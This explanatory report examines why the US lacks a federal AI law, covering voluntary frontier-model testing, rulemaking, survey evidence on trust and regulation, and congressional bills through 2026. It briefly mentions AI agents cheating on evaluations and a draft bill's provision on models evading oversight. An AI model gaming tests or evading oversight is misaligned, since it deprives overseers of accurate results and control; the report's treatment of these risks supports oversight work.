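# Distrust, scientific integrity rules and the capacity of US governments to regulate AI

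## What a government needs in order to regulate AI

As of December 2026 the United States has no comprehensive federal law on artificial intelligence (AI), although members of both chambers of Congress have introduced dozens of AI bills, as Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, compared the AI policies of seven countries and the European Union. They found that the American approach rests largely on presidential policy and on powers that older laws gave federal agencies, while the states supply many of the binding rules for particular uses.

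Federal oversight of frontier models, the most capable general AI models available, is voluntary. The Commerce Department has a small unit that tests them. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Under agreements with developers, it can evaluate models before and after public release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In June 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to design another voluntary framework for giving the government early access to advanced models. Officials finalized it in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) in September.

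On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI in general and does not mean a machine cleverer than people (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). In early December the companies agreed to deadlines for their pledges. By December 31 each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

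Several states have gone further. New York and California have passed laws on frontier models, and Colorado has one on discrimination by algorithms. The federal Justice Department has intervened in xAI's lawsuit against the Colorado law, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

One explanation for the lack of a federal AI law is that governments have become less able to write and enforce rules for AI because Americans have lost confidence in their institutions, the government has weakened the protections around its own science, and presidential priorities have changed. Whether this is right depends partly on what a government needs in order to regulate AI.

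### Five parts of regulatory capacity

Regulatory capacity is a government's ability to write rules and enforce them. It is made up of legal authority, expertise, information, money and independence.

An agency needs legal authority to regulate AI, and it has only the powers that Congress has given it. No federal statute requires developers to submit frontier models for testing before release, so the testing center works through voluntary agreements, which companies can legally decline to sign. NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists these agreements among the center's tasks.

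Expertise means having people who can tell whether a rule would work and whether a company is following it. For AI, this takes engineers, and Prabhakar and colleagues add lawyers, auditors and specialists in the fields where the systems operate. Testing also takes expertise, because a score means very little if the examiner can't spot cheating. The center's research blog has a post on cheating in evaluations of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own.

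Agencies cannot regulate without information, according to a rulemaking guide from the Center for Effective Government, an advocacy group. They get it from their own studies and surveys, other agencies, consultants and the companies they regulate. A handful of firms hold much of the information a regulator would want about frontier models. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 imposed testing and reporting requirements on developers, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, according to the law firm Linklaters. Federal testers now depend heavily on what developers agree to show them. Outsiders in turn depend on what the testers publish, and in June 2026 Senator Budd's office (2026) wrote about reports that the federal testing center had been told to stop publishing its findings.

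A government needs money to pay for the staff and computers. The testing center has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

Independence, meaning that officials can report findings their superiors or the industry would rather not hear, is the hardest part to measure. In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior officials of the testing center to the White House, according to The Information, whose account Reuters relayed in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics of closer White House control told the Associated Press, in a story ABC News carried, that the center's findings could be altered or muted to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps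 more money. Control from above also has a democratic justification, since voters can remove a president but not a laboratory director.

For car safety, the federal government has long had both the tests and the power to act on them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars carrying dummies into walls, analyzes the data, shares the results with the public and then prescribes national safety standards. The AI testing center can run equivalent tests but has no power to prescribe standards.

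### From statute to binding rule

Rulemaking is the procedure an agency uses to turn a power given by Congress into a binding rule. Suppose Congress wanted every developer of a frontier model to check, before releasing it, whether it could help someone make a biological weapon.

The first step would be a statute. *The Federal Rulemaking Process* (Congressional Research Service, 2011) describes how regulations generally start with an act of Congress and set the specific requirements by which agencies carry it out. The statute might create a duty to test AI models and name an agency to decide which models are covered, which tests to run and what result is bad enough to delay a release. Members of Congress may hear from scientists at this stage, but no law requires them to. They can also decide how much the agency will have to prove later. For instance, the car safety statute requires standards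 to be practicable, meet the need for safety and be stated in objective terms, which an agency cannot achieve without measurements.

Next, the agency gathers evidence and writes a proposed rule. For the imagined testing rule, it would need evidence that some models give real help with biological weapons, that the chosen test detects this, and that the rule's benefit justifies the cost to developers. Much of this is a scientific question that is currently difficult to answer. If the agency wants to collect new data, it must first send its plan to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office that also reviews rules.

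The agency then publishes the proposal and invites public comment. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the general law on how agencies make rules, sets no minimum comment period. Executive Order 12866, on regulatory review, recommends at least 60 days, according to the *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025) from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program. A developer could use this time to submit its own test results, and an academic could argue that the proposed test measures the wrong thing. The agency has to answer the serious objections, so it needs staff who understand them.

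The White House reviews significant rules twice, before the agency publishes the proposal and before it issues the final version. OIRA examines the agency's analysis of costs and benefits and checks whether the rule fits the president's policies. According to Harvard EELP, OIRA generally finishes within 90 days, or 45 for some rules it has seen before, and can extend a review once by 30 days. The president can have a rule stopped at this stage even if the evidence for it is strong.

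The agency then publishes the final rule, which ordinarily takes effect at least 30 days later. Opponents can still challenge the rule in court, where a judge may strike down all or part of it, and Congress can pass a measure blocking it, as Newman explains in *The Essential Guide to the Regulatory Process*.

Agencies also need evidence to defend their rules in court. Judges set aside rules they find "arbitrary" or "capricious". In practice, they ask whether the agency looked at the relevant data and explained its choice. In the best-known case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court overturned the car safety agency's decision to drop a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts because the agency had not adequately explained it. So an administration that wants to remove an existing rule needs a sound record too. Since 2024, courts have also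 stopped deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, which makes it riskier for an agency to stretch an old law to cover a new technology such as AI.

This dependence on evidence connects AI regulation to the rules on government science. An agency's scientific integrity policy prohibits altering, suppressing or misusing scientific findings and specifies who hears complaints. If officials can distort a finding without consequence, the agency may propose the wrong rule, no rule, or one that a court strikes down. That is why the Gold Standard Science order of May 2025 (Executive Order 14303) matters for AI regulation. It directed agencies to revise or rescind the integrity policies of the preceding four years.

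Rulemaking is also slow. The usual periods for two White House reviews, public comment and the wait before a rule takes effect add up to seven to nine months, not counting the time spent on drafting, research and reading comments. Voluntary guidance avoids nearly all of this. Prabhakar and colleagues point out that it can also cover a practice in more detail than a binding law does, but a company that ignores it faces no penalty.

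### Who does what in Washington

Besides OIRA, five federal bodies matter most for AI.

- Congress passes the statutes, decides how much money agencies get, and can overturn their rules.
- The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president on science and technology and coordinates policy across agencies; its director, Michael Kratsios, attended the meeting that produced the December deadlines.
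- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, develops measurement methods and technical standards, including a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI.
- The testing center, which sits within NIST, evaluates models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and also has the job of guarding American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.
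- The Federal Trade Commission enforces laws against unfair or deceptive business practices, and can investigate and sue an AI company as it would any other.

The Federal Trade Commission is the only one of the four executive bodies on this list with general power to sue a company over how it treats its customers.

### Unable or unwilling

Spelled out, the explanation that starts from distrust makes a series of claims:

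1. Many people have low confidence in the federal government, in scientists or in AI companies, and their distrust weakens support for federal AI rules. (Distrust of AI companies might well have the opposite effect, so the three need separate measurement.)
2. Without steady public support Congress passes no general AI law, and agencies gain no new authority.
3. A White House that puts innovation first steers agencies away from new rules and toward voluntary agreements, commitments that no law compels a company to keep.
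4. Weaker scientific integrity policies make it easier for political appointees, the officials who arrive and leave with an administration, to alter or hold back findings that a rule would need.
5. Career staff, the civil servants who stay from one administration to the next, leave the government, outside advisers lose their places, and expertise goes with them.
6. The testing center has too little money and independence to supply the missing information.
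7. Agencies with fewer people and less evidence enforce even the older laws less.
8. States cannot make up the difference, because they lack federal expertise and because Washington threatens them with preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law.

These claims do not all depend on one another. A president opposed to new rules could prevent most of them even if the public trusted the government completely and its agencies were superb. Congress could fail to agree for reasons unrelated to science. The inaction to be explained is only the absence of binding federal rules made for AI. Voluntary agreements and the enforcement of older laws are forms of action and count separately.

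The main difficulty is telling a government that cannot regulate AI from one that chooses not to, since the result in both cases is no law. One way to tell is to ask whether, if the president and Congress decided tomorrow that they wanted a binding testing rule, the agencies could write one that would survive in court and then enforce it. If they could, only the will is missing today, and if they could not, capacity is missing too.

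The June 2026 order on AI is a fairly clear case of a government choosing not to require licenses for AI models. In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump attributed American leadership in AI to the industry's talent and to a refusal to stifle it with "overly burdensome regulation". He acknowledged that advanced AI raises new national security concerns, and proposed to address them by working closely with companies so that the best and most secure technology reaches users quickly. The order directs agencies to set up classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks, and invites developers to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. It also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license or permit for releasing one. An administration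 with these views would not require licenses even if it had all the experts it wanted.

A government that chooses not to regulate AI can later become unable to. The president revoked the 2023 reporting requirements with one signature. A later president who wanted a testing rule would need evidence to support it and would have to start with whatever the companies had chosen to share in the meantime. Inability can also be mistaken for unwillingness, because officials who lack the staff to enforce a rule have a good reason to prefer a voluntary agreement and may sincerely describe it as the better policy.

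## Does public distrust weaken support for AI rules?

The distrust explanation depends on two claims about public opinion. The first is that Americans have lost confidence in the institutions that would write AI rules or supply the evidence for them, which is easy to show. The second is that people without that confidence support the rules less. This is much more doubtful, and according to one well-known theory, distrust makes people want more regulation.

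### How far Americans trust Washington, scientists and AI companies

Since 1958, pollsters have asked Americans how often they trust the government in Washington to do what is right. *Public Trust in Government* (Bell, 2025), a Pew Research Center compilation of polls, reports that 2% answered "just about always" and 15% "most of the time" in September 2025. The combined figure was 73% in 1958 and 77% in 1964, and has rarely reached 30% since 2007. Gallup asks about how well the government handles domestic and international problems and about each of its three branches. *Trust in Federal Government Sinks to New Depths* (Jones, 2026) reports that trust was at a record low on all of these questions in October 2026.

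People think better of particular agencies. *How Americans View Federal Agencies* (Atske 2026) describes another Pew survey from October 2026, in which Americans viewed eight of 12 agencies more favorably than unfavorably. The National Park Service, the National Weather Service and the Postal Service did especially well. These views matter for AI rules because an agency would write and enforce them, and the Weather Service is a scientific body in the Commerce Department, like the AI testing center. But people see the work of these three agencies for themselves, while very few will ever meet someone who evaluates AI models.

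Americans trust scientists far more than they trust the federal government. In 2024, 76% had at least a fair amount of confidence that scientists act for the good of the public, according to Pew figures that Mills and St. Clair cite in *The Strange New Politics of Science*, a 2025 essay in Issues in Science and Technology. That share was 11 percentage points lower than at the start of the pandemic in 2020, and it was 22 points lower among Republicans than among Democrats.

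*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 and found that 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate the use of AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. The share with little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly was 59% in both years. Opinion within the parties changed more than these national totals. In this table, each party includes independents who lean toward it, and "latest" means September 2025 for trust in Washington and February 2026 for the AI questions.

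| Answer | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, latest | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust Washington always or most of the time (Bell) | 35% | 9% | 11% | 26% |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI (Gottfried and colleagues) | 54% | 74% | 70% | 61% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly (Gottfried and colleagues) | 59% | 65% | 60% | 53% |

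Democrats and Republicans switched places in their confidence in the government to regulate AI when the White House changed hands. Bell notes that since the 1970s, trust in government has been consistently higher in the president's party than in the other one. Confidence in the government to regulate AI seems to follow the same pattern, so a good part of it probably just reflects what people think of the president.

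The wording of the question matters too. In March 2025 Pew asked about 3,600 people how much they trusted the United States, the European Union and China to regulate AI effectively, as the local news site Mahoning Matters reported. According to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, 44% trusted the United States a lot or some and 47% had little or no trust in it. The Next Web (2026) gives the party split: 54% of Republicans had at least some trust, against 36% of Democrats. The 20-point gap between the 47% and the 67% of February 2026 should not be read as a rise in distrust, because the 2025 question was about "the U.S." and the 2026 one about "the U.S. government", with different answer options. The comparable earlier figure is the 62% from 2024.

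Some people also have little confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively for reasons that don't lead them to oppose rules. A libertarian who thinks officials don't understand the technology will report little confidence and has a reason to oppose rules. But a Democrat who wants strict rules and expects the Trump administration to write none will give the same answer.

### Two theories of trust and regulation

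The economists Philippe Aghion, Yann Algan, Pierre Cahuc and Andrei Shleifer argued in *Regulation and Distrust* (2010) that distrustful people demand more regulation. In their model, people grow up either civic-minded or not. Civic-minded business owners do no harm, while other owners may pollute or sell shoddy goods. The community then votes on whether to restrict who can open a business. Restrictions keep harmful owners out, but officials come from the same population, so many of them take bribes where few people are civic-minded.

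In the model, voters leave business unregulated when most people are civic-minded, because it then does little damage. If most people are not civic-minded, voters prefer restrictions, because even corrupt control seems better than none. Parents then have little reason to raise honest children, since the system runs on bribes, and distrust persists. The two stable outcomes are therefore high trust with light regulation and low trust with heavy regulation. The model also implies that people in low-trust countries want more regulation even though they know their government is corrupt.

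The cross-country evidence is consistent with this. Aghion and colleagues found heavier regulation, measured by things such as the number of steps needed to open a business, in countries where fewer survey respondents said most people can be trusted. Individuals who distrusted other people or companies also tended to favor more state control of the economy. But the study covered trust in fellow citizens and in business, and mostly rules on starting a firm or employing people, not rules for a new technology.

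The political scientist Marc Hetherington seems to take the opposite view in *Why Trust Matters* (2005). He argues that support for many liberal programs in the United States fell because people stopped trusting the government to run them, not because people became more conservative. Most people know little about the details of a program, so they rely on their general opinion of the government. Trust should matter most for programs that require people to sacrifice for others, such as welfare, and much less for programs that nearly everyone expects to benefit from, such as Social Security pensions.

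The theories conflict less than they seem to, because Aghion and colleagues are mainly concerned with distrust of other people and companies, and Hetherington with distrust of the government. Both theories imply that someone who distrusts AI companies but trusts Washington should want rules. They can disagree about people who distrust both, a common combination in the United States today. Aghion and colleagues' theory implies that these people still want rules, while Hetherington's implies that their support depends on who seems to bear the burden. A requirement to test models before release costs developers money and protects everybody else, so distrust of Washington should reduce support for it only a little. Distrust could reduce support more if people came to believe that the rule would mean losing their jobs, useful products or the country's lead over China.

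### What surveys on AI have found

Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, tested the effect of both kinds of trust on support for restricting AI. They surveyed 1,099 American adults online from May to July 2023, in a sample that resembled the census in age, education, race, gender, income and region. Respondents rated their agreement, on seven-point scales, with slowing AI development through public campaigns or government regulation. They also rated bans on AI smarter than humans, on data centers large enough to train it, and on sentient AI. Average support was 4.8 for slowing AI and 4.7 for the bans, where 4 is neutral.

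The researchers then estimated how support varied with each kind of trust, holding constant the other kinds, demographics, political orientation and exposure to AI. They measured everything in standard deviations. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one person's answer and the average.

| One standard deviation more of | Change in support for slowing AI | Change in support for bans |
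|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | +0.23 | +0.20 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.11 |
| Trust in AI technology | −0.37 | −0.39 |

These figures partly support both theories. People who trusted the government more were more supportive of restrictions, as Hetherington would expect, and so were people who trusted AI companies less, as Aghion and colleagues would expect. Perceived risk was a much stronger influence than either kind of trust. When the researchers added it to the analysis, it was associated with 0.49 more support for slowing AI and 0.59 more for bans, and the figures for trust in government dropped to 0.16 and 0.12.

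The effect of trust in government may be even smaller than these modest estimates, because the measure averaged three questions and only one was about trust. The other two were about whether governments have the power to regulate AI and can enforce the rules effectively, which is closer to a belief about regulatory capacity. When Bullock and colleagues repeated the analysis with the trust question alone, the effect shrank to 0.09 for both outcomes. Believing that governments can regulate AI seems to matter more for support than trusting them does.

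More surprisingly, the unadjusted relationship is in the opposite direction. People who rated governments higher on the single trust question were less supportive of slowing AI (a correlation of −0.28) and of bans (−0.20). Correlations range from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. For the three-question measure, the correlations were close to zero.

This happens because people who trust government also tend to trust companies and AI. Someone who scores one standard deviation above average on the three-question measure of trust in government will typically be 0.50 standard deviations above average in trust in companies and 0.39 above in trust in AI. Their trust in government adds 0.23 to their support for slowing AI. Their trust in companies subtracts 0.27 × 0.50, or about 0.14, and their trust in AI subtracts 0.37 × 0.39, again about 0.14. The total is −0.05, which matches the survey's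 raw correlation between trust in government and support for slowing AI.

The likely effect of falling trust depends on what people stop trusting. These figures suggest that support for restrictions would weaken slightly if Americans lost trust in the government alone, but would hardly change if they lost trust in AI companies and AI at the same time. Even if everyone's trust in government fell by a full standard deviation, the 0.23, taken at face value, implies that average support for slowing AI would drop only from 4.8 to about 4.4, which is still more for than against.

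A newer and larger survey found no clear effect of trust in government. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,012 in the United States. Respondents rated their agreement that AI "requires regulation", again on a seven-point scale, and Americans averaged 5.4. Across the seven countries, people with high confidence in their government scored 0.12 points higher than otherwise similar people with low confidence. The standard error was 0.08, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to 0.28. People who saw AI as a high risk scored 0.63 points higher than those who saw it as a low risk.

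This survey also does not support Aghion and colleagues, since distrust of technology firms was not associated with more support for regulation. But the estimates pool countries as different as China and Brazil, and the American pattern may differ. The survey question is also very easy to agree with, and when nearly everyone thinks a technology needs some regulation, there is little disagreement for trust to explain.

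In the rest of the study, each respondent saw nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war, and picked one from each pair. The proposals differed in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. The researchers varied these features at random so they could measure how much each one affected people's choices. A proposal aimed at safety was about 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than one aimed at innovation. Rules written by governments had an advantage of about 3 points over rules written by technology firms, as did international rules over national ones. The American respondents also preferred safety and government-written rules but had no clear preference between national and international rules.

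More than two in five American respondents failed an attention check. But across the seven countries, the respondents who passed had much the same preferences, if anything slightly stronger.

Trust did matter for one of these choices, as people with more confidence in their government more strongly preferred rules written by governments to rules written by firms. Lundgren and Tallberg did not plan this comparison in advance, so the result is only suggestive. If it holds up, distrust affects who people want to write the rules more than whether they want rules. That could shape American policy, because a public with little faith in federal agencies may be easier to satisfy with industry pledges and outside auditors.

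### Why one survey cannot show what falling trust does

The claim is that Americans' support for AI rules falls as they lose trust in the government. The survey by Bullock and colleagues can't show this, partly because it compared different people with one another in the summer of 2023 rather than following the same people over time.

Distrust may be a result of the lack of federal AI rules as well as a possible cause. A person who wants AI rules and sees Washington fail to produce any has good reason to lose confidence in it. The Next Web interpreted Pew's 2026 results this way, suggesting that the public had noticed the lack of a coherent federal framework.

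Party is another complication. Joe Biden was president in the summer of 2023, and 25% of Democrats trusted Washington that June, compared with 8% of Republicans, according to Bell. A person who trusted the government was therefore more likely to be a Democrat. Bullock and colleagues did not adjust for party, but they did adjust for whether people called themselves liberal or conservative, which removes some of this problem. Today a person who trusts Washington is more likely to be a Republican, so repeating the survey now might show a weaker relationship between trust and support, or even the opposite one.

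The question format may also play a part. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them. One of the questions on government power asked respondents how much they agreed with a statement, as did the questions on slowing AI and on bans. Habitual agreement would make these answers rise and fall together even if trust had no effect on policy views. The single trust question used a slider from "not at all" to "very much", which might partly explain why its effect was so much smaller.

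An experiment could better test whether distrust weakens support for AI rules. Researchers could give half of a sample an accurate account of an agency that handled a new technology well, give the other half an accurate account of one that handled it badly, and ask everyone about AI rules. If the accounts changed trust and support changed with it, that would be evidence that trust affects support. Interviewing the same people before and after a change of president would also help. Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test causes with their data and call for experiments of this sort.

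The closest thing to a test so far is the shift in trust between the parties. The share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose by 20 points between 2024 and 2026. If distrust of the government weakened support for rules, Democrats' support should have fallen. But in *Most Americans say government regulates AI 'too little,' survey shows*, Weingarten (May 2026) reported that majorities of both parties in a University of Pennsylvania survey said the government had done too little to regulate AI. This counts against the theory but doesn't refute it, because Democratic support might have been even higher without the loss of trust.

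History also suggests that falling trust does not necessarily lead to less regulation. The share of Americans who trusted Washington always or most of the time fell from 77% in 1964 to 36% in 1974. In the same decade, Congress passed the Clean Air Act of 1970, the Occupational Safety and Health Act and the Consumer Product Safety Act, which are among the country's most ambitious regulatory laws. But trust in 1974 was still twice as high as it is today, and it may matter more once it is very low.

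### Distrust of science and dislike of regulation

Distrust of scientists could weaken support for AI rules in a different way. Much of the case for testing frontier models rests on what researchers have found about their dangers, and someone who doubts the researchers may see no need for the tests. The administration presents its Gold Standard Science order as a way to restore trust in science. But if people distrust science because they already dislike regulation, their distrust is not the source of their opposition.

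The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway argue that conservatives came to distrust science because they already distrusted government. In their account, the distrust of government came from American business leaders, who spent decades turning the public against government regulation and succeeded in the Reagan years. This is plausible for climate change and public health, where scientific findings have led fairly directly to rules.

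Mills and St. Clair think this account is too simple, partly because of the timing. In the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, Republicans trusted science more than Democrats did through the 1970s, the Reagan years and the 1990s, and fell below them only around 2008. The gap became extreme under Donald Trump, when free-market ideas were losing influence in the party. Oreskes and Conway reply that self-described conservatives, as distinct from Republicans, have been losing trust in science since the late 1970s.

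In *Politicization of Science in the Public Sphere* (2012), the sociologist Gordon Gauchat used General Social Survey data from 1974 to 2010 and found that conservatives went from having the most trust in science to having the least, which fits the dates Oreskes and Conway give. But as Mills and St. Clair point out, Gauchat also concluded that conservatives' distrust of science did not follow the pattern of their distrust in political institutions, as it should have if one had spilled over into the other.

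Mills and St. Clair make the same argument with Pew's figures. Republican trust in the government rises and falls with control of the White House, while Republican trust in science does not. This weakens Oreskes and Conway's argument less than it seems to, because trusting the government in Washington is different from liking regulation. In February 1985, according to Bell, 62% of Republicans trusted the government always or most of the time. The president then was Ronald Reagan, who wanted to shrink the government, so Republicans could consistently trust him and dislike federal rules.

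The stronger objection is that many Republicans now distrust science that has nothing to do with federal rules. Mills and St. Clair cite Gallup polls in which the share of Republicans with a positive view of the pharmaceutical industry fell from 45% in 2020 to 13% in 2023. The share of Democrats was 23% in both years. In a 2024 survey, people who called themselves extremely conservative were the most likely to have no trust in research by technology companies. People who only wanted business left alone would be unlikely to answer this way.

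Mills and St. Clair suggest that distrustful people have moved to the right. People without a college degree and religious people are less likely to know any scientists or to see their own values reflected in scientific institutions, and these groups have increasingly voted Republican. Education also matters within each party. Even among Democrats, trust in scientists is nearly 30 points higher among people with a bachelor's degree than among people with a high school education or less. If Mills and St. Clair are right, neither distrust of science nor dislike of regulation is the main cause of the other, and the two have ended up in the same party partly because its membership has changed. They offer this as a hypothesis, and trends in national surveys can't confirm it.

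Distrust of scientists may not weaken support for AI rules as it does for climate rules. A person who distrusts climate scientists has little reason to want limits on oil companies, but Americans who distrust scientists have often been wary of AI too. In Edelman's 2024 survey on trust, Americans on the right were 41 points more likely than those on the left to resist or hesitate over a group of innovations that included AI. Someone who distrusts both scientists and technology companies could well want strict rules for AI.

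Republican distrust of AI companies may be easing. In early 2025, Mills and St. Clair wondered whether the alliance between Trump and technology executives would soften conservative attitudes toward the industry. A year later, Gottfried and colleagues found that the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in AI companies had fallen from 60% to 53%, which is still a majority.

### Public support without a law

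Nearly two-thirds of Americans think the government has done too little to regulate AI, according to the survey Weingarten reported. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. Lundgren and Tallberg also estimated the popularity of each possible combination of their three features. The least popular was a national approach that puts innovation first and leaves the rules to technology firms. Lundgren and Tallberg think this roughly describes current American policy.

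So it is hard to blame the lack of a law on public opposition. Distrust might still matter in ways that these surveys can't detect. They measure what people favor, not how much they care, and a voter who thinks AI needs more regulation may never choose a candidate on that basis. The questions also don't mention what regulation would cost. People may like the idea of AI rules but turn against a particular bill once opponents tell them its costs, and on Hetherington's theory this is when distrust of the government should reduce support the most.

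A federal AI law would also have to give enforcement powers to a president whom one party's voters deeply distrust. Only 9% of Democrats trusted the federal government in September 2025, under Trump, and only 11% of Republicans did in May 2024, under Biden. Legislators in either party might reasonably hesitate to create powers that the other party would soon control, even if their own voters wanted the rules. AI companies also lobby Congress over the details of bills that most voters who want AI regulated will never read.

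## Why Congress has not passed a general AI law

Congress began serious work on AI in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but it has not passed a general law. Some members have tried to regulate AI companies, others have tried to stop the states from doing so, and a few have tried to do both in one bill.

### Private briefings and stalled bills, 2023 to 2024

In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic Senate majority leader, announced a plan for bipartisan AI legislation. He wanted senators to learn about the technology first, so that autumn he held nine private "AI Insight Forums", where executives, researchers and advocates briefed them. Four senators, two from each party, published a roadmap in May 2024. It called for at least $32 billion a year for non-defense AI research and mostly left committees to work out rules for companies.

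Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, partly blame the secrecy for what followed, arguing that without open hearings, neither the press nor the public understood the proposals or why they were needed. Schumer blamed Senate Republicans for walking away from negotiations. Secrecy probably wasn't decisive, because committees also held public hearings on AI in those years, including a widely watched one with OpenAI's Sam Altman in May 2023, and those didn't produce a general law either.

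In September 2023 the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley proposed that an independent body should license the developers of advanced models, but the Senate never voted on it. Hickok and Rotenberg list other bipartisan bills that failed, including bills against deceptive AI in elections, for disclosure in political advertising, for safeguards on high-risk systems and for the protection of personal data. In July 2024 supporters tried to pass two of the election bills by unanimous consent, a shortcut that works only if no senator objects, but a Republican objected.

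The House set up a task force with 12 members from each party. Its report, released in December 2024 about two weeks before that Congress ended, made 89 recommendations and favored adding to the law gradually, sector by sector.

### A ban on state laws, 2025

Republicans controlled both chambers and the White House from January 2025, and the main AI proposal in Congress became a ban on state AI laws. In May the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Senate Republicans changed the ban into a condition for receiving federal broadband money. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

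The ban failed for lack of Republican support. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, but budget bills of this type need only a simple majority, which Republicans had with 53 seats. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican whose state protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices, abandoned a compromise she had negotiated and led the effort to remove the ban. The final vote against the ban was larger than the actual opposition to it, because even Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had championed the ban, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose.

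Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, returned in September with a framework he called "light-touch". His bill would have let companies request two-year waivers from certain federal regulations, and one of the framework's five pillars was to prevent "burdensome" state AI rules, according to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025). In December, Republican leaders dropped another proposed block on state AI laws from the annual defense bill. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, said both sides were "kind of dug in", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. President Trump then issued an executive order against state AI laws.

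These proposals would have reduced the number of binding rules for AI. Their failure therefore shows only that Congress would not stop the states from regulating AI, not that Congress is unable to regulate it.

### Federal rules in exchange for state ones, 2026

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It covered developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Their main duty would have been to publish a plan for assessing and managing "catastrophic risk", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft defined this as a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or of causing over $1 billion in property damage. The plan also had to cover how a developer protects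 its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how it manages the risk that a model used inside the company will evade oversight. The draft would also have required audits of developers twice a year and put the federal testing center into law, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

In return, the draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still have regulated how people use the models. Trahan's office acknowledged that the draft would displace a California law on disclosing training data. It also said the draft would "federalize" the frontier model laws of California, New York and Illinois, while state attorneys general would keep the power to enforce the new standards.

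House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), although three of its six sponsors were Democrats. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn a floor for state legislation into a ceiling. His group had already run advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but objected that states had done far more for child safety and consumer protection than it would.

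The sponsors could answer that the draft left state laws on the use of AI alone, but developing a model is hard to separate from using it. For instance, if a state required chatbots to refuse certain requests from children, a company might have to train its model differently, and its lawyers could argue that the state was regulating development.

The research organization LawAI called the draft the best attempt yet at a federal framework for frontier AI but advised Congress not to pass it as written. LawAI wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. Industry and labor groups also opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

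On July 23 Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its five original cosponsors. This table compares it with the draft, using the accounts by Roll Call and Tech Times and the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office.

| | Great American AI Act (June draft) | FRONTIER Act (July bill) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development, measured over three years |
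| Outside checks | Audits twice a year | Yearly audits, plus continuous assessment of the very largest developers |
| Civil penalties | Up to $1 million a day | Up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |
| State laws | No state laws specifically on AI development for three years | No new state duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting |

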